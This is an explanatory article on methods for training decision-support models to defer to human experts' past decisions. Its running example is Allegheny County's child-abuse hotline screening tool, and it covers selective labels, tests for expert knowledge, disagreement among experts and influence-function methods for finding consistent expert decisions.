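# Learning to defer to human decisions: trading accuracy on the main label against the outcomes people act on

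## The recorded outcome, the human decision and the aim behind both

Decision-support models give a person a score to consult before making a decision. Developers usually train these models on past cases to predict one outcome that an organisation happens to record, which may capture only part of what the decision-makers care about. The organisation also records what those people decided in each case. Methods for learning to defer to human decisions use this expert judgment, either by using past decisions in training or by leaving some new cases to a person. The more a model relies on the decisions, the less accurate it tends to be on the recorded outcome and the better it tends to do on other outcomes that the experts track.

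Much of the research concerns a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone such as a teacher calls to report a suspicion, a call screener decides whether the call warrants an investigation. The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant people in the household, before generating a risk score, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since August 2016. Staff weigh the score alongside their own experience. They may open an investigation ("screen in" the call), arrange services, or offer lighter support, according to the department's public page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

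The human decision, D, is 1 if the screener sent a past call to investigation and 0 if not. The primary label, Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) chose removal from home as the label for the second version of the county's tool, so Y = 1 if the child went into out-of-home care within two years of the call. X is everything the model can use as input, such as earlier child-welfare cases, jail records and birth records. The screener wants to know whether the child is at risk. This is the construct of interest, Yc, and the county's database does not record it.

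### Why removal from home is not the whole aim

Removal is the most drastic step a child-welfare agency takes. Suppose a mother has a drug problem, and her family gets through it with treatment and a weekly visit from a caseworker. The screener was right to send the call about her child for investigation. But the child stayed at home, so the case has Y = 0 in the training data, the same label as a groundless call from an angry neighbour. A model trained only on Y learns to score the two calls alike.

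Such children are common. In 2023, about 887,000 children in the United States received services after a child-protection agency responded to a report, according to federal figures summarised by the Child Welfare League of America. Agencies provide these services to families at home as well as to children in foster care. Of the children whom agencies classed as victims, 56.0% received services, as did 19.9% of those not classed as victims, so even an official finding of maltreatment misses some of the need that agencies respond to.

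De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call the difference between the construct of interest and the primary label the construct gap. Better prediction of the label does not close this gap. To see why, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and listing the worries that remain. With a perfect forecast of removals, the screener would still not know which of the other families needed help.

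Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, concede that a model trained on placements may be predicting how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying danger to the child. They compared scores with hospital records, which exist whether or not the county investigates. Compared with other referred children, those on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later injury visit and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury classed as abusive. For cancer, which a risk score for abuse should not predict, the odds ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.61). The developers took the weak link with cancer as a sign that the score identifies abuse in particular. That reading is generous, because the cancer interval includes 1.46, and among non-Black children the cancer ratio was 1.68, with an interval that excludes 1. The comparison does link the score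 to some kind of harm, but it can provide little information about families who needed help before anyone got hurt.

Agencies can also overlook the gap when they describe a tool. The department's public page presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is close to Yc, but the 2019 methodology describes a model that predicts court-ordered placement.

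Since Yc is unrecorded, researchers look for recorded outcomes that reflect parts of it. A human-aligned outcome is one that the experts' decisions track better than the primary label does, and that developers keep out of training to use as a check. The 2021 preprint of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* used two candidates from the hotline: whether the family received services, and whether investigators substantiated the allegation (found evidence to support it).

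Predicting such an outcome well is different from agreeing with the decisions. A model that reproduced every screening decision, prejudices included, would agree with D perfectly but might still do badly at identifying the families who went on to receive services. These outcomes are also imperfect measures of need, because the agency that investigates a family helps record what happened to it.

### Selective labels: no investigation, no recorded outcome

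If the county does not investigate a call, nobody learns whether an investigation would have ended in removal, so Y is recorded only where D = 1. The developers of the 2019 tool had 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral, but could train on only the 45,801 that screeners had sent for investigation. The other 44% had no usable label. Nationally, agencies screened out a larger share. They received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 federal fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

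Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, spelled out the consequence for training. A developer wants P(Y=1 | X), the probability of the outcome for any case with features X. Training on the recorded cases gives P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability among cases that an expert had already picked out. The two are related by

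P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) · P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) · P(D=0 | X),

where Y, for a call that nobody investigated, means what an investigation would have led to. The data contain every term except P(Y=1 | X, D=0).

An invented example shows how much that term can matter. Suppose 100 calls look identical in the county's database. Screeners send 20 of them for investigation because of something in the callers' accounts that nobody typed in, and 8 of the 20 end in removal. A model trained on the investigated calls learns a risk of 40%. If investigating the other 80 would have led to 4 more removals, the risk across all 100 calls is 12%. But the county never observes those 4, so it can conclude from its records only that the risk is between 8%, if none of the 80 would have ended in removal, and 88%, if all of them would have.

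Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) defined the placement score as the risk of placement within two years "if the referral is screened-in". That definition covers any call, but the training data support it only if the calls that screeners turned away would have had the same outcomes as similar recorded calls that they sent on.

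Sometimes the records contain no similar cases to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges detain every such defendant, the records contain no released ones, and a model's predictions for the group are extrapolation. A standard correction weights each recorded case by 1/P(D=1 | X), so that cases of a kind that experts rarely select count for more, but it fails here because the group has no released defendants to weight.

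Selective labels also make testing one-sided. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a lender that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officer was right when the officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused. They could not show this when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

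The first version of Allegheny County's tool included a second model, which predicted whether somebody would report a screened-out child again within two years. This label was available for screened-out calls, but it was further from what screeners care about. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the model from the second version. High scores could come from custody disputes in which people call repeatedly about the same issue, initial referral was the most racially disproportionate step in the system, and screening staff found the high-scoring calls less and less worth investigating.

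The two problems are separate. If the county investigated every call for a year, it would have complete labels for that year, but the construct gap would be just as wide. Although the screener's judgment may be poor, the human decision D has an advantage over Y on both problems. The county records D for every call, investigated or not, and the screener considers more than removal when making it.

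### Two meanings of "defer"

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the phrase "learning to defer" for models that can hand a case to a person. On each case, the model either predicts or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to a human. Earlier work on "rejection learning" let models abstain when they were unsure, and learning to defer also accounts for the person's strengths and weaknesses. In the paper's example, a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but it should predict anyway if the doctor is even worse at detecting it.

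A model can also defer by learning from what people decided in the past. Its training data then includes whether screeners sent each past call on or turned it away, and the finished model may well score every new call. In their 2018 workshop paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues did this by assigning the label "no investigation" to calls that screeners would almost never send on.

Both are forms of learning to defer, and in each a developer can vary the degree of deference, meaning how far human decisions rather than the primary label determine the output. In a deferral model, the developer can attach a penalty to every PASS, and a higher penalty means the model sends fewer cases to the person. In a model that learns from past decisions, the developer chooses how many training cases take their label from D.

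The approaches differ most in how they treat the label Y. Madras and colleagues treat it as the truth, so their model hands a case to a person when that person seems more likely to predict Y correctly. By that standard, a screener who sends a struggling family for investigation has made an error if the child is never removed. Guerdan and colleagues therefore class this method among those that assume the label and the outcome of interest are the same. They class learning from consistent expert decisions among the methods that try to correct for the difference, on the assumption that experts who agree are right.

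Learning to defer also fits a hotline awkwardly. Its basic version assumes that the person adopts the model's prediction whenever the model makes one. Allegheny's screeners decide on every call, so a PASS would mean that a call arrives without a score.

### Scores, cut-offs and the trade-off

A score is the number a model assigns to a case, often an estimated probability, and it lets an agency rank its cases. The cut-off p is the share of cases the agency selects for action, starting from the highest score, and the agency applies it by setting a threshold on the score. Allegheny's tool reports the ranking directly, on a scale from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the child-referral records, so a 20 places a child in the top 5%. Under the 2019 policy, a referral that scored above 17 and involved a child of 16 or younger went to investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to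 justify the override in writing.

Precision at the top p% is the share of the selected cases that have a given outcome. Suppose a model scores ten calls that the county investigated, and the highest scores are 0.91, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. A 30% cut-off selects the top three calls, which is equivalent to setting a threshold between 0.55 and 0.62. If two of the three children were later removed from home and one of the three families received services, precision at the top 30% is 67% for removal and 33% for services.

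Suppose a developer retrains the model with more weight on past decisions, and this changes the ranking. All three families in the new top three received services, and one of them had a child removed. Precision falls to 33% for removal and rises to 100% for services.

An agency can act on only so many cases, so when the ranking moves towards what experts respond to, some cases that would have ended in the recorded outcome drop below the threshold. This trade-off tends to occur but is not inevitable. Precision on both outcomes could improve if the experts' decisions carry information missing from the labels, or worsen if the decisions are careless or prejudiced.

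### How the idea developed

The hand-over approach and the use of past decisions developed at almost the same time. Madras and colleagues posted their preprint in November 2017 and published a conference version in 2018. In July 2018 De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova presented their paper at a workshop on fairness in machine learning. They cited the work on deferral and pointed out that those methods depend on knowing how accurate the model is, but under selective labels nobody can measure the accuracy of either the model or the human on the unlabelled cases.

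The workshop paper was mainly about missing labels. It assumed that screeners decide by predicting Y, so a confident decision could substitute for an unrecorded Y. Only its closing discussion raised the possibility that screeners were weighing a broader set of harms than removal, in which case a model trained on their decisions would predict a hybrid of the two.

That afterthought became the main argument. The January 2021 preprint presented expert decisions as a rich but imperfect source of information that could make up for some of the limits of recorded labels. A revision followed in July 2022, and *Management Science* published the final version in 2025, with Jeanselme as an additional author. The journal version opens with the construct gap and proposes learning from experts where they agree with one another and from recorded outcomes everywhere else. It tests this approach in a simulated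 clinic and on the Allegheny hotline data.

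## Checking whether the human decisions deserve weight

Before giving past decisions any weight, a developer needs to know how the primary label fails to capture the construct of interest and whether the decisions come closer to it. A bad label alone does not justify deferring to experts, because they may also be wrong.

### How the label goes wrong

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram to separate five problems with labels. At the hotline, the screener decides using the recorded features X and information missing from the database, such as what the caller said. The decision can then change both the child's actual safety and the outcome the county records.

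Measurement error is a systematic difference between Yc and the label that stands in for it, and it can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when decisions influence outcomes. An intervention effect occurs when a social worker's visit prevents the removal that the model is trained to predict. Selective labels leave the screened-out calls without an outcome. Selection bias means that past decisions selected some kinds of family more often than others, so the recorded outcomes over-represent those families. Confounding occurs when something unrecorded, such as a detail the caller mentioned, influences both the decision and the outcome, so reweighting by X cannot fully repair the data.

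A developer should work out which of the five problems are present, because human decisions do not remedy all of them. Guerdan and colleagues list learning from consistent experts as a way to reduce only measurement error and selection bias.

They also recommend checking a label against other recorded outcomes. A developer trains a model on one label and tests it on several others that experts consider relevant. If a model trained to predict removals also gives high scores to families with substantiated allegations, the removal label reflects more than the removal decision itself. The model should also not predict unrelated outcomes, which the cancer comparison in Allegheny County was meant to check.

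Developers sometimes know that a label is wrong and use it anyway. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead* (2025), examined ten articles on tools that use the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions. Three of the tools had a label that could not serve the main clinical goal, and in all three cases the developers acknowledged the problem:

- Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority criteria. They trained on past triage categories that did not always follow those criteria, because relabelling the records would have taken too much work.
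- De Hond and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect depression that clinicians were missing in cancer patients, but their data marked the missed patients as not depressed.
- Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain. Their records showed which treatments patients had been referred to, with no follow-up on whether the treatments worked.

Each team continued with a goal the data could support, such as saving time or measuring what an extra data source adds. Ten articles on one type of tool are too few to estimate how common this is. But all three labels were records of clinicians' decisions, so these cases are a warning to anyone who hopes to repair a label with human decisions.

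### Comparing the two models case by case

The next step is to train an outcome model and a decision model on the same features and compare their predictions. For a call with features x, the decision model estimates P(D=1 | X=x), the chance that a screener would send it for investigation. The outcome model estimates P(Y=1 | X=x, D=1), the chance of removal among investigated calls with those features. An appendix to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* plots the two predictions against each other and divides the plot into regions. The table gives rival explanations for the four main regions.

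| What the models predict | If the experts are right | If the experts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two probabilities are similar | The recorded outcomes bear out the decisions | The decisions and the label share an error |
| Experts almost never investigate, so there are no outcomes | They can safely rule these calls out | They overlook a risk and nobody finds out |
| Experts are unpredictable, but the outcome model is confident | They use information missing from the database | They decide carelessly |
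| Experts almost always investigate, but the outcome model predicts low risk | They respond to harm that the label leaves out | They overestimate the risk to this group |

According to the appendix, agreement confirms the decisions, and a model trained on the label then adds nothing to one that copies the experts. But the agreement may come from a self-fulfilling prophecy, a problem the same paper discusses. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to do badly, the patient's death matches their forecast even if treatment would have worked.

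Where experts almost never investigate, the outcome model is extrapolating, so its disagreement with them is no evidence that they are wrong.

Where screeners are unpredictable, they may be acting on what they hear on the phone. The outcome model can then overstate the risk of the calls they turn away, as in the earlier example of 100 calls that look identical in the database. But if screeners pick half the calls in some group at random to investigate, and 80% of those end in removal, then about 80% of the calls they turned away would also have ended in removal if investigated, and the screeners are missing many children.

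Suppose screeners investigate 95% of calls about parents with a history of drug use, and only 5% of those calls end in removal. These families may need treatment and support, which would suggest a construct gap, or the screeners may have an exaggerated fear of drug users. Screeners may also investigate without expecting removal because they think a 5% chance justifies a visit. That would require neither a construct gap nor a mistake. Human-aligned outcomes can help tell these explanations apart. If many of the families go on to receive services, a construct gap becomes more likely.

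In a fifth region, the experts can be right only if they both use unrecorded information and aim at something the label leaves out. For example, screeners might investigate half the calls in a group, and few of those calls might end in removal.

The records alone cannot settle which explanation holds. The comparison is mainly useful for choosing which cases to examine by other means.

### Testing for knowledge that the data lack

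One of the rival explanations, that experts use information missing from the database, is open to a statistical test. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from the null hypothesis that, among cases with the same features X, the human prediction has no connection with the outcome. The test works as follows:

1. Match cases into pairs whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
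2. Count the errors in the real data, meaning the cases in which the human prediction differs from the outcome.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human predictions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share serves as the p-value.

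If the experts know nothing relevant beyond X, chance determines which member of a pair received which prediction, so swapping the two predictions should lower the error as often as it raises it. A swap changes the error only when the two cases differ in both prediction and outcome. Using more pairs gives the test more power but requires matching cases that are less alike. A difference in X may then explain the difference in predictions, which raises the risk of wrongly concluding that the experts know something beyond X.

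Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated each physician's choice to admit or discharge as a prediction of whether the patient would have an adverse outcome: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of discharge. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk for such patients.

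The physicians caught 99% of the patients who had adverse outcomes, whereas a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have caught only 73%. The physicians were less accurate, however. They admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while the rule would have been right 79% of the time.

The test showed that the physicians also knew something the score did not include. For example, they may have learned from talking to patients which ones were taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Among 500 pairs with identical inputs, swapping the decisions raised the error in 21 pairs and lowered it in 2. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 30,000 tries. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so the test needs a lot of data even with nine features.

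It is harder to find out which patients the physicians understand better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to judge the physicians group by group. When they grouped patients by score alone, the physicians' decisions still tracked adverse outcomes at most score levels. The physicians therefore add information on average, but this does not show for which patients a hospital should trust them over the score.

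### What the test can miss

The test detects knowledge about Y, so experts who aim at something else can fail it. Suppose two calls look identical in the database, and the screener investigates only the one in which the caller describes a mother who wants help with her drinking. The family receives treatment, and neither child leaves home. Swapping the two decisions does not change the number of errors, so the test does not register the screener's skill. Alur and colleagues note that they address only accuracy. An analyst could rerun the test with a human-aligned outcome in place of Y.

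At a hotline, however, any outcome that depends on an investigation has a selective labels problem, because it is recorded only for the calls that screeners investigate. The informative pairs are those in which screeners investigated one call and turned the other away, so one outcome in each pair is missing. The emergency-room study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. A hotline would need a similar way to track the calls it turned away, such as hospital records of injuries. Close matches would also be hard to find, since the Allegheny data contain over 800 variables.

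Passing the test is a better argument for keeping a person involved than for training a model on past decisions. The test detects information that is absent from X, and a decision model that sees only X cannot use that information on a new call. A model could learn most easily from the decisions when experts agree on every case of a certain kind because of something in X. But both members of each pair then have the same decision, so swapping them changes nothing.

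The original test also assumes that the human prediction does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful when the "prediction" is an action such as an investigation. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to actions, using records from a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University. Advisers had software that flagged students at risk, and they logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. The researchers matched students on background data such as high-school grades, swapped the records of who had received a given kind of help, and checked whether that help was linked to grades or to enrolment the next term. They looked for both positive and negative links because good advisers give more help to students in trouble, who may still do worse than their classmates even if the help worked.

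Five of the 20 kinds of help had a significant link. For example, developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, while advice about problems with progress towards a degree was associated with lower ones. The five accounted for 67% of all the help that advisers logged, and Schechtman and colleagues describe this share as "potentially" expertly targeted. The 67% is a high estimate because it counts every use of the five kinds of help, and all five p-values, after correction for multiple tests, fell between 0.040 and 0.050. Some of the links may also have causes other than the advisers' expertise. For instance, students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for a recommended schedule.

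Schechtman and colleagues also proved that no analysis of such records can show whether advice was expertly targeted without further assumptions. They define advice as expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it works better because of that choice. To prove this result, they constructed two causal models that produce identical data on actions and outcomes, one with expert targeting and one without. They therefore turned to the advisers' written comments, which showed that advisers considered students' money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals.

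### Disagreement among experts

The methods so far pool all the experts, so they do not show whether two screeners would treat the same call alike. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025, *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*) asked 49 Norwegian child-welfare professionals to read ten fictitious cases and rate the care each child was receiving from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Inter-rater reliability was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.60), where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement no better than chance.

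Some raters were stricter than others on every case, which explained 24.7% of the variation among ratings of the same case. An agency could reduce that part by showing staff how their ratings compare with their colleagues'. Most of the variation came from raters being stricter than colleagues on one case and more lenient on another. In a second survey, 44 professionals rated specific concerns, such as drug misuse or the risk of violence, and the researchers averaged these ratings. Reliability was 0.54, not a significant improvement.

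Professionals also disagreed in an earlier Spanish study by Mosteiro and colleagues (2018), which Nordmo and colleagues cite. Of those who read the same case description, 62% recommended keeping the family together and 38% recommended separating it.

Real decisions may be more consistent than these individual judgments of short written cases, because the Norwegian services make major decisions in teams that review the whole file. But hotline screeners often have limited information too, and if they differ this much, the recorded decision depends partly on who answered the phone. A model trained to follow decisions everywhere would learn that chance variation as if it were expertise. Agreement also varied widely between the Norwegian cases, and the ratings of some were spread almost at random across the scale. This is a reason to defer only where experts agree, and a developer must first estimate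 from the records where they do.

### Shared knowledge or shared error

Even complete agreement does not show that the experts are right. If every screener turns away a certain kind of call, they may all know that it is harmless, or they may all have learned the same mistake from their training or from one another. The records look the same in both cases because they contain no outcomes for these calls and no screener who decided differently. If every screener investigates a certain kind of call, outcomes do exist, but a low removal rate could mean either that the investigations were unnecessary or that the label leaves out some needs. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* acknowledges that its central assumption, that consistent experts are correct, cannot be tested with such data.

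The paper suggests checking how the difference between the share of a sensitive group, such as a racial minority, that a model would select and the share it would select of everyone else changes when the model starts learning from human decisions. If the difference changes sharply in the direction of a known prejudice, the decisions may reflect that prejudice. But a change can also be a correction. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a model that used healthcare costs as its measure of need. It disadvantaged Black patients because providers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Any better measure of need would have changed the shares selected.

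An agency needs evidence from outside its records to tell whether human decisions reflect knowledge or error. It can get some by having several independent experts review the full files for a sample of cases without seeing the original decisions. The sample should include cases on which staff nearly always agree as well as those on which the two models conflict. Expert panels are expensive. Members drawn from the same profession may also share its errors, so it helps to include people with a different background.

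When written guidelines rest on good evidence, checking past decisions against them takes less work. In the ear, nose and throat example, comparing past triage with the hospital's criteria was enough to show that the past categories were unreliable.

The most direct way to check the calls that screeners always turn away is to follow up a random sample of them. The agency could check hospital records or offer the families a voluntary visit. If it followed 300 such children and none suffered the harm in question, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. If harm turned out to be as common as among the investigated calls, the screeners would all be making the same mistake, and a model trained on their decisions would repeat it on every similar call.

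## Finding the cases on which experts agree

Nordmo and colleagues could measure agreement directly because all their professionals rated the same ten cases. A hotline's records rarely allow this, because one screener usually handles each call and nobody knows what a colleague would have done. The *Management Science* version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* presents a method for inferring agreement from decisions that different people made on different cases. The method first uses a decision model to find calls on which the screeners' decision is almost certain. It then checks that this near-certainty does not come from a single screener.

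### How much one decision per case can reveal

Suppose two immigration judges each grant asylum in half of their cases, and no case goes to both. Their records could look the same whether they would agree on every case or on none. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, use this example to distinguish agreement from similar average rates. If one judge would grant a share p of a pool of cases and the other would grant a share q of the same pool, they would agree on at least |1 − p − q| of the cases and at most 1 − |p − q|. This range is 0% to 100% when p and q are both 50%, and 90% to 100% when both are 5%. When each case has only one decision, the records are therefore informative about agreement mainly where nearly all decisions go the same way.

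The same pattern appears in the asylum applications that Auerbach and Sobel analysed, filed between 2007 and 2014. In West Los Angeles, judges granted 8.8% of applications. Each of the 20 busiest judges there would have agreed with colleagues on more than 70% of cases, even on the least favourable assumption about how their decisions were related. In New York, where judges granted 55.8% of applications, this minimum ranged from about 33% to just over 50% across judges. High agreement in a strict court isn't evidence of skill, because judges who refused every application would also agree on every case.

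These bounds assume that judges draw from the same pool of cases, but agencies seldom assign cases that evenly. Some immigration courts assign judges at random, though certain judges may still receive more cases of one type, such as those involving minors, and some judges never serve at the same time. Auerbach and Sobel therefore compared each judge only with colleagues who were due in court on the same day. At a hotline, a screener on the night shift might take most of the calls from hospitals, and the only Spanish speaker might take most of the calls in Spanish. Either screener's habits could then be mistaken for a consensus on calls that colleagues rarely take.

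### Near-certain decisions

Let f(x) be the decision model's estimate of P(D=1 | X=x). The developer picks a small number δ, such as 0.05. If f(x) is below δ, screeners almost never investigate calls with features x, and if it is above 1 − δ, they almost always do. Calls at either extreme are candidates for the high-consistency set.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 in their 2018 workshop paper, but only at the lower end, because they wanted labels for calls that had none. This added little, because their model gave near-certain predictions for many of the calls that screeners investigated but few of those they turned away. The later method uses both ends because a near-certain decision to investigate, even with the outcome on record, may reflect a need that the primary label misses.

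A threshold on f(x) is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, screeners investigated about 4% of the calls to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 4%. A developer can check calibration by grouping held-out calls by predicted probability and counting the investigations in each group. Selective labels do not affect this check, because the county records D for every call.

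If the model is calibrated, screeners investigated fewer than 5% of all the calls it scores below 0.05. That rate is an average, and it can be badly wrong for some of those calls. Suppose the model assigns 4% to 1,000 calls. In 900 of them the true chance of investigation is 1%, and in the other 100 it is 31%. The expected number of investigations is 9 + 31 = 40, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but screeners are far from unanimous about the 100. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error from this hidden variation, and shows that sorting scores into bins increases it.

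The hidden variation may track a characteristic that people care about. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) points out that a forecaster can be calibrated on average but not for one gender. Developers can repeat the check for groups they name in advance, such as families with infants, but only a perfect predictor would pass for every possible group. As *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) explains, for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains only the cases it gets wrong.

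### When one screener looks like a consensus

Calibration also ignores who made each decision. Suppose 2,000 calls look identical in the database and a hotline has 20 screeners. One screener takes 1,905 of the calls and investigates none. The other 19 take five calls each and investigate four of the five. Together they investigate 76 of the 2,000 calls, or 3.8%, so a calibrated model places all of these calls below δ, even though 19 of the 20 screeners would usually have investigated. The 2018 method did not guard against this and would have labelled the calls "no investigation" because of one screener's decisions.

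With more than 800 variables, hardly any two calls are alike, so the developer can't tabulate how different screeners decided identical calls. The prediction for one call depends on many others that resemble it in different respects, and the developer needs to know how much each screener's past decisions contribute to that prediction. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* uses influence functions to estimate each screener's contribution.

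### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its training data. The obvious way to measure what a training case contributes is to delete it and retrain the model, which is too slow to repeat for every case. Koh and Liang instead calculate how the fitted model would shift if that case counted very slightly more in training. To apply the idea to an expert, the developer gives slightly more weight to all the cases that the expert handled and works out how the prediction for call x would move. The influence of expert e is

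I_e(x) = −∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_e.

Reading from the right:

- g_e is the gradient of the training loss, added up over the cases that expert e handled. The loss measures how badly the model fits the decisions, and the gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make the fit to this expert's cases worse fastest. In logistic regression, a case contributes its features multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the actual decision, so decisions that the model already predicts well add almost nothing.
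- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows a large shift in directions where the rest of the data offer little resistance and a small one where they offer a lot.
- ∇f(x) measures how the prediction for call x responds to a change in each parameter. An expert can have a strong effect on the model and still have no influence on this call, if the parameters that shift are irrelevant to it.
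- The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, so the parameters move against the gradient.

Giving this expert more weight would push the prediction towards investigation if I_e(x) is positive and towards screening out if it is negative.

For the 2,000 identical calls, the formula for a screener's influence reduces to their share of the calls multiplied by the difference between their own investigation rate and the overall rate. For the screener who took 1,905 calls, that is 0.9525 × (0 − 0.038), or about −0.036. For each of the other 19, it is 0.0025 × (0.80 − 0.038), or about +0.0019. Those 19 influences add up to about +0.036 and exactly cancel the negative one.

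### Three summaries and a rule

With 20 screeners, every call now has 20 influences. The method reduces them to three numbers.

The centre of mass shows whether influence is spread across the experts or concentrated in a few. The developer ranks the experts by the size of their influence, ignoring its sign, so that the most influential has rank 1. The centre of mass is the average rank, with each rank weighted by the size of that expert's influence:

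centre of mass = Σ k·|I₍ₖ₎| / Σ |I₍ₖ₎|,

where I₍ₖ₎ is the influence of the expert at rank k.

Suppose 20 screeners each handle 50 calls of some kind and never investigate any. Developers usually train with a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the predicted probability a little above zero. Giving any one screener more weight then lowers that probability by the same small amount, so the influences are equal and the centre of mass is the plain average of 1 to 20, which is 10.5, the highest value possible with 20 experts. If one screener instead handled 981 of the 1,000 calls and the other 19 handled one each, the first would have 98.1% of the influence, and the centre of mass would fall to 0.981 × 1 + 0.019 × 11, or about 1.2. Nobody has disagreed with that screener, but there is hardly any evidence of what the others would do.

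Aligned influence measures how far the experts push the prediction in the same direction. It is high when nearly all the influence points one way and low when the pushes cancel out. The centre of mass is not enough by itself, as the example of the 2,000 calls shows. Half of the total influence belongs to the screener at rank 1, and the other half is spread evenly over ranks 2 to 20, which average 11. The centre of mass is therefore 6, which does not reveal that one screener dominates. Aligned influence is low, however, because that screener pushes the prediction down while all the others push it up.

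The third summary is the largest influence of any expert, again ignoring sign. It handles a case in which the first two are unreliable. If all 20 screeners investigate exactly 4% of the calls of some kind, giving more weight to any of them does not change the prediction. All the influences are then close to zero, and ratios between them are mostly noise. The small influences are still good evidence of agreement, because no screener departs from the common pattern.

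The full rule places a past case in the high-consistency set if it meets all three conditions:

1. The predicted probability of investigation is below δ or above 1 − δ.
2. Either the centre of mass is above γ₁ and aligned influence is above γ₂, or the largest influence is below γ₃.
3. The expert's actual decision matches the near-certain prediction.

The threshold γ₁ has to suit the number of experts, since the highest possible centre of mass is 10.5 with 20 experts and 25.5 with 50. γ₃ has to be very small, or the second half of condition 2 would admit cases that the first half is meant to exclude. A lower δ or γ₃, or a higher γ₁ or γ₂, makes the set smaller and the evidence of agreement stronger. Looser thresholds admit more cases, so the model relies more on human decisions.

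Condition 3 excludes calls on which the screener's decision differed from the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives a call a 2% chance of investigation, but the caller describes a child locked in a cellar, a detail the database doesn't record, and the screener orders an investigation. Without condition 3, this call would count as one that experts agree to turn away. Because the condition excludes it, the call keeps its recorded outcome, which is whether the child was removed from home. A call that a screener turned away despite a near-certain prediction of investigation is also excluded, but at a hotline such a call has no recorded outcome.

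De-Arteaga and colleagues made a related point in 2018 about information that only the screener has. When this information leads screeners to decide differently on calls that look alike, the decision model's predictions are uncertain and the calls do not qualify. Calls can still qualify if the information rarely comes up, as in the case of the cellar, because a few unusual decisions barely change the predicted probability.

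### An expert who sees almost all the women

Suppose one doctor at a clinic sees 95% of the women and treats none of them, while the other doctors treat most of the few women they see. A decision model trained on these records would learn that women almost never get treatment, and its predictions for them would look like a consensus. The influence conditions should keep the women out of the high-consistency set, because the other doctors' decisions raise the predicted chance of treatment while the first doctor's lower it. If γ₂ is too low, however, the method can still count the first doctor's habit as agreement among the doctors.

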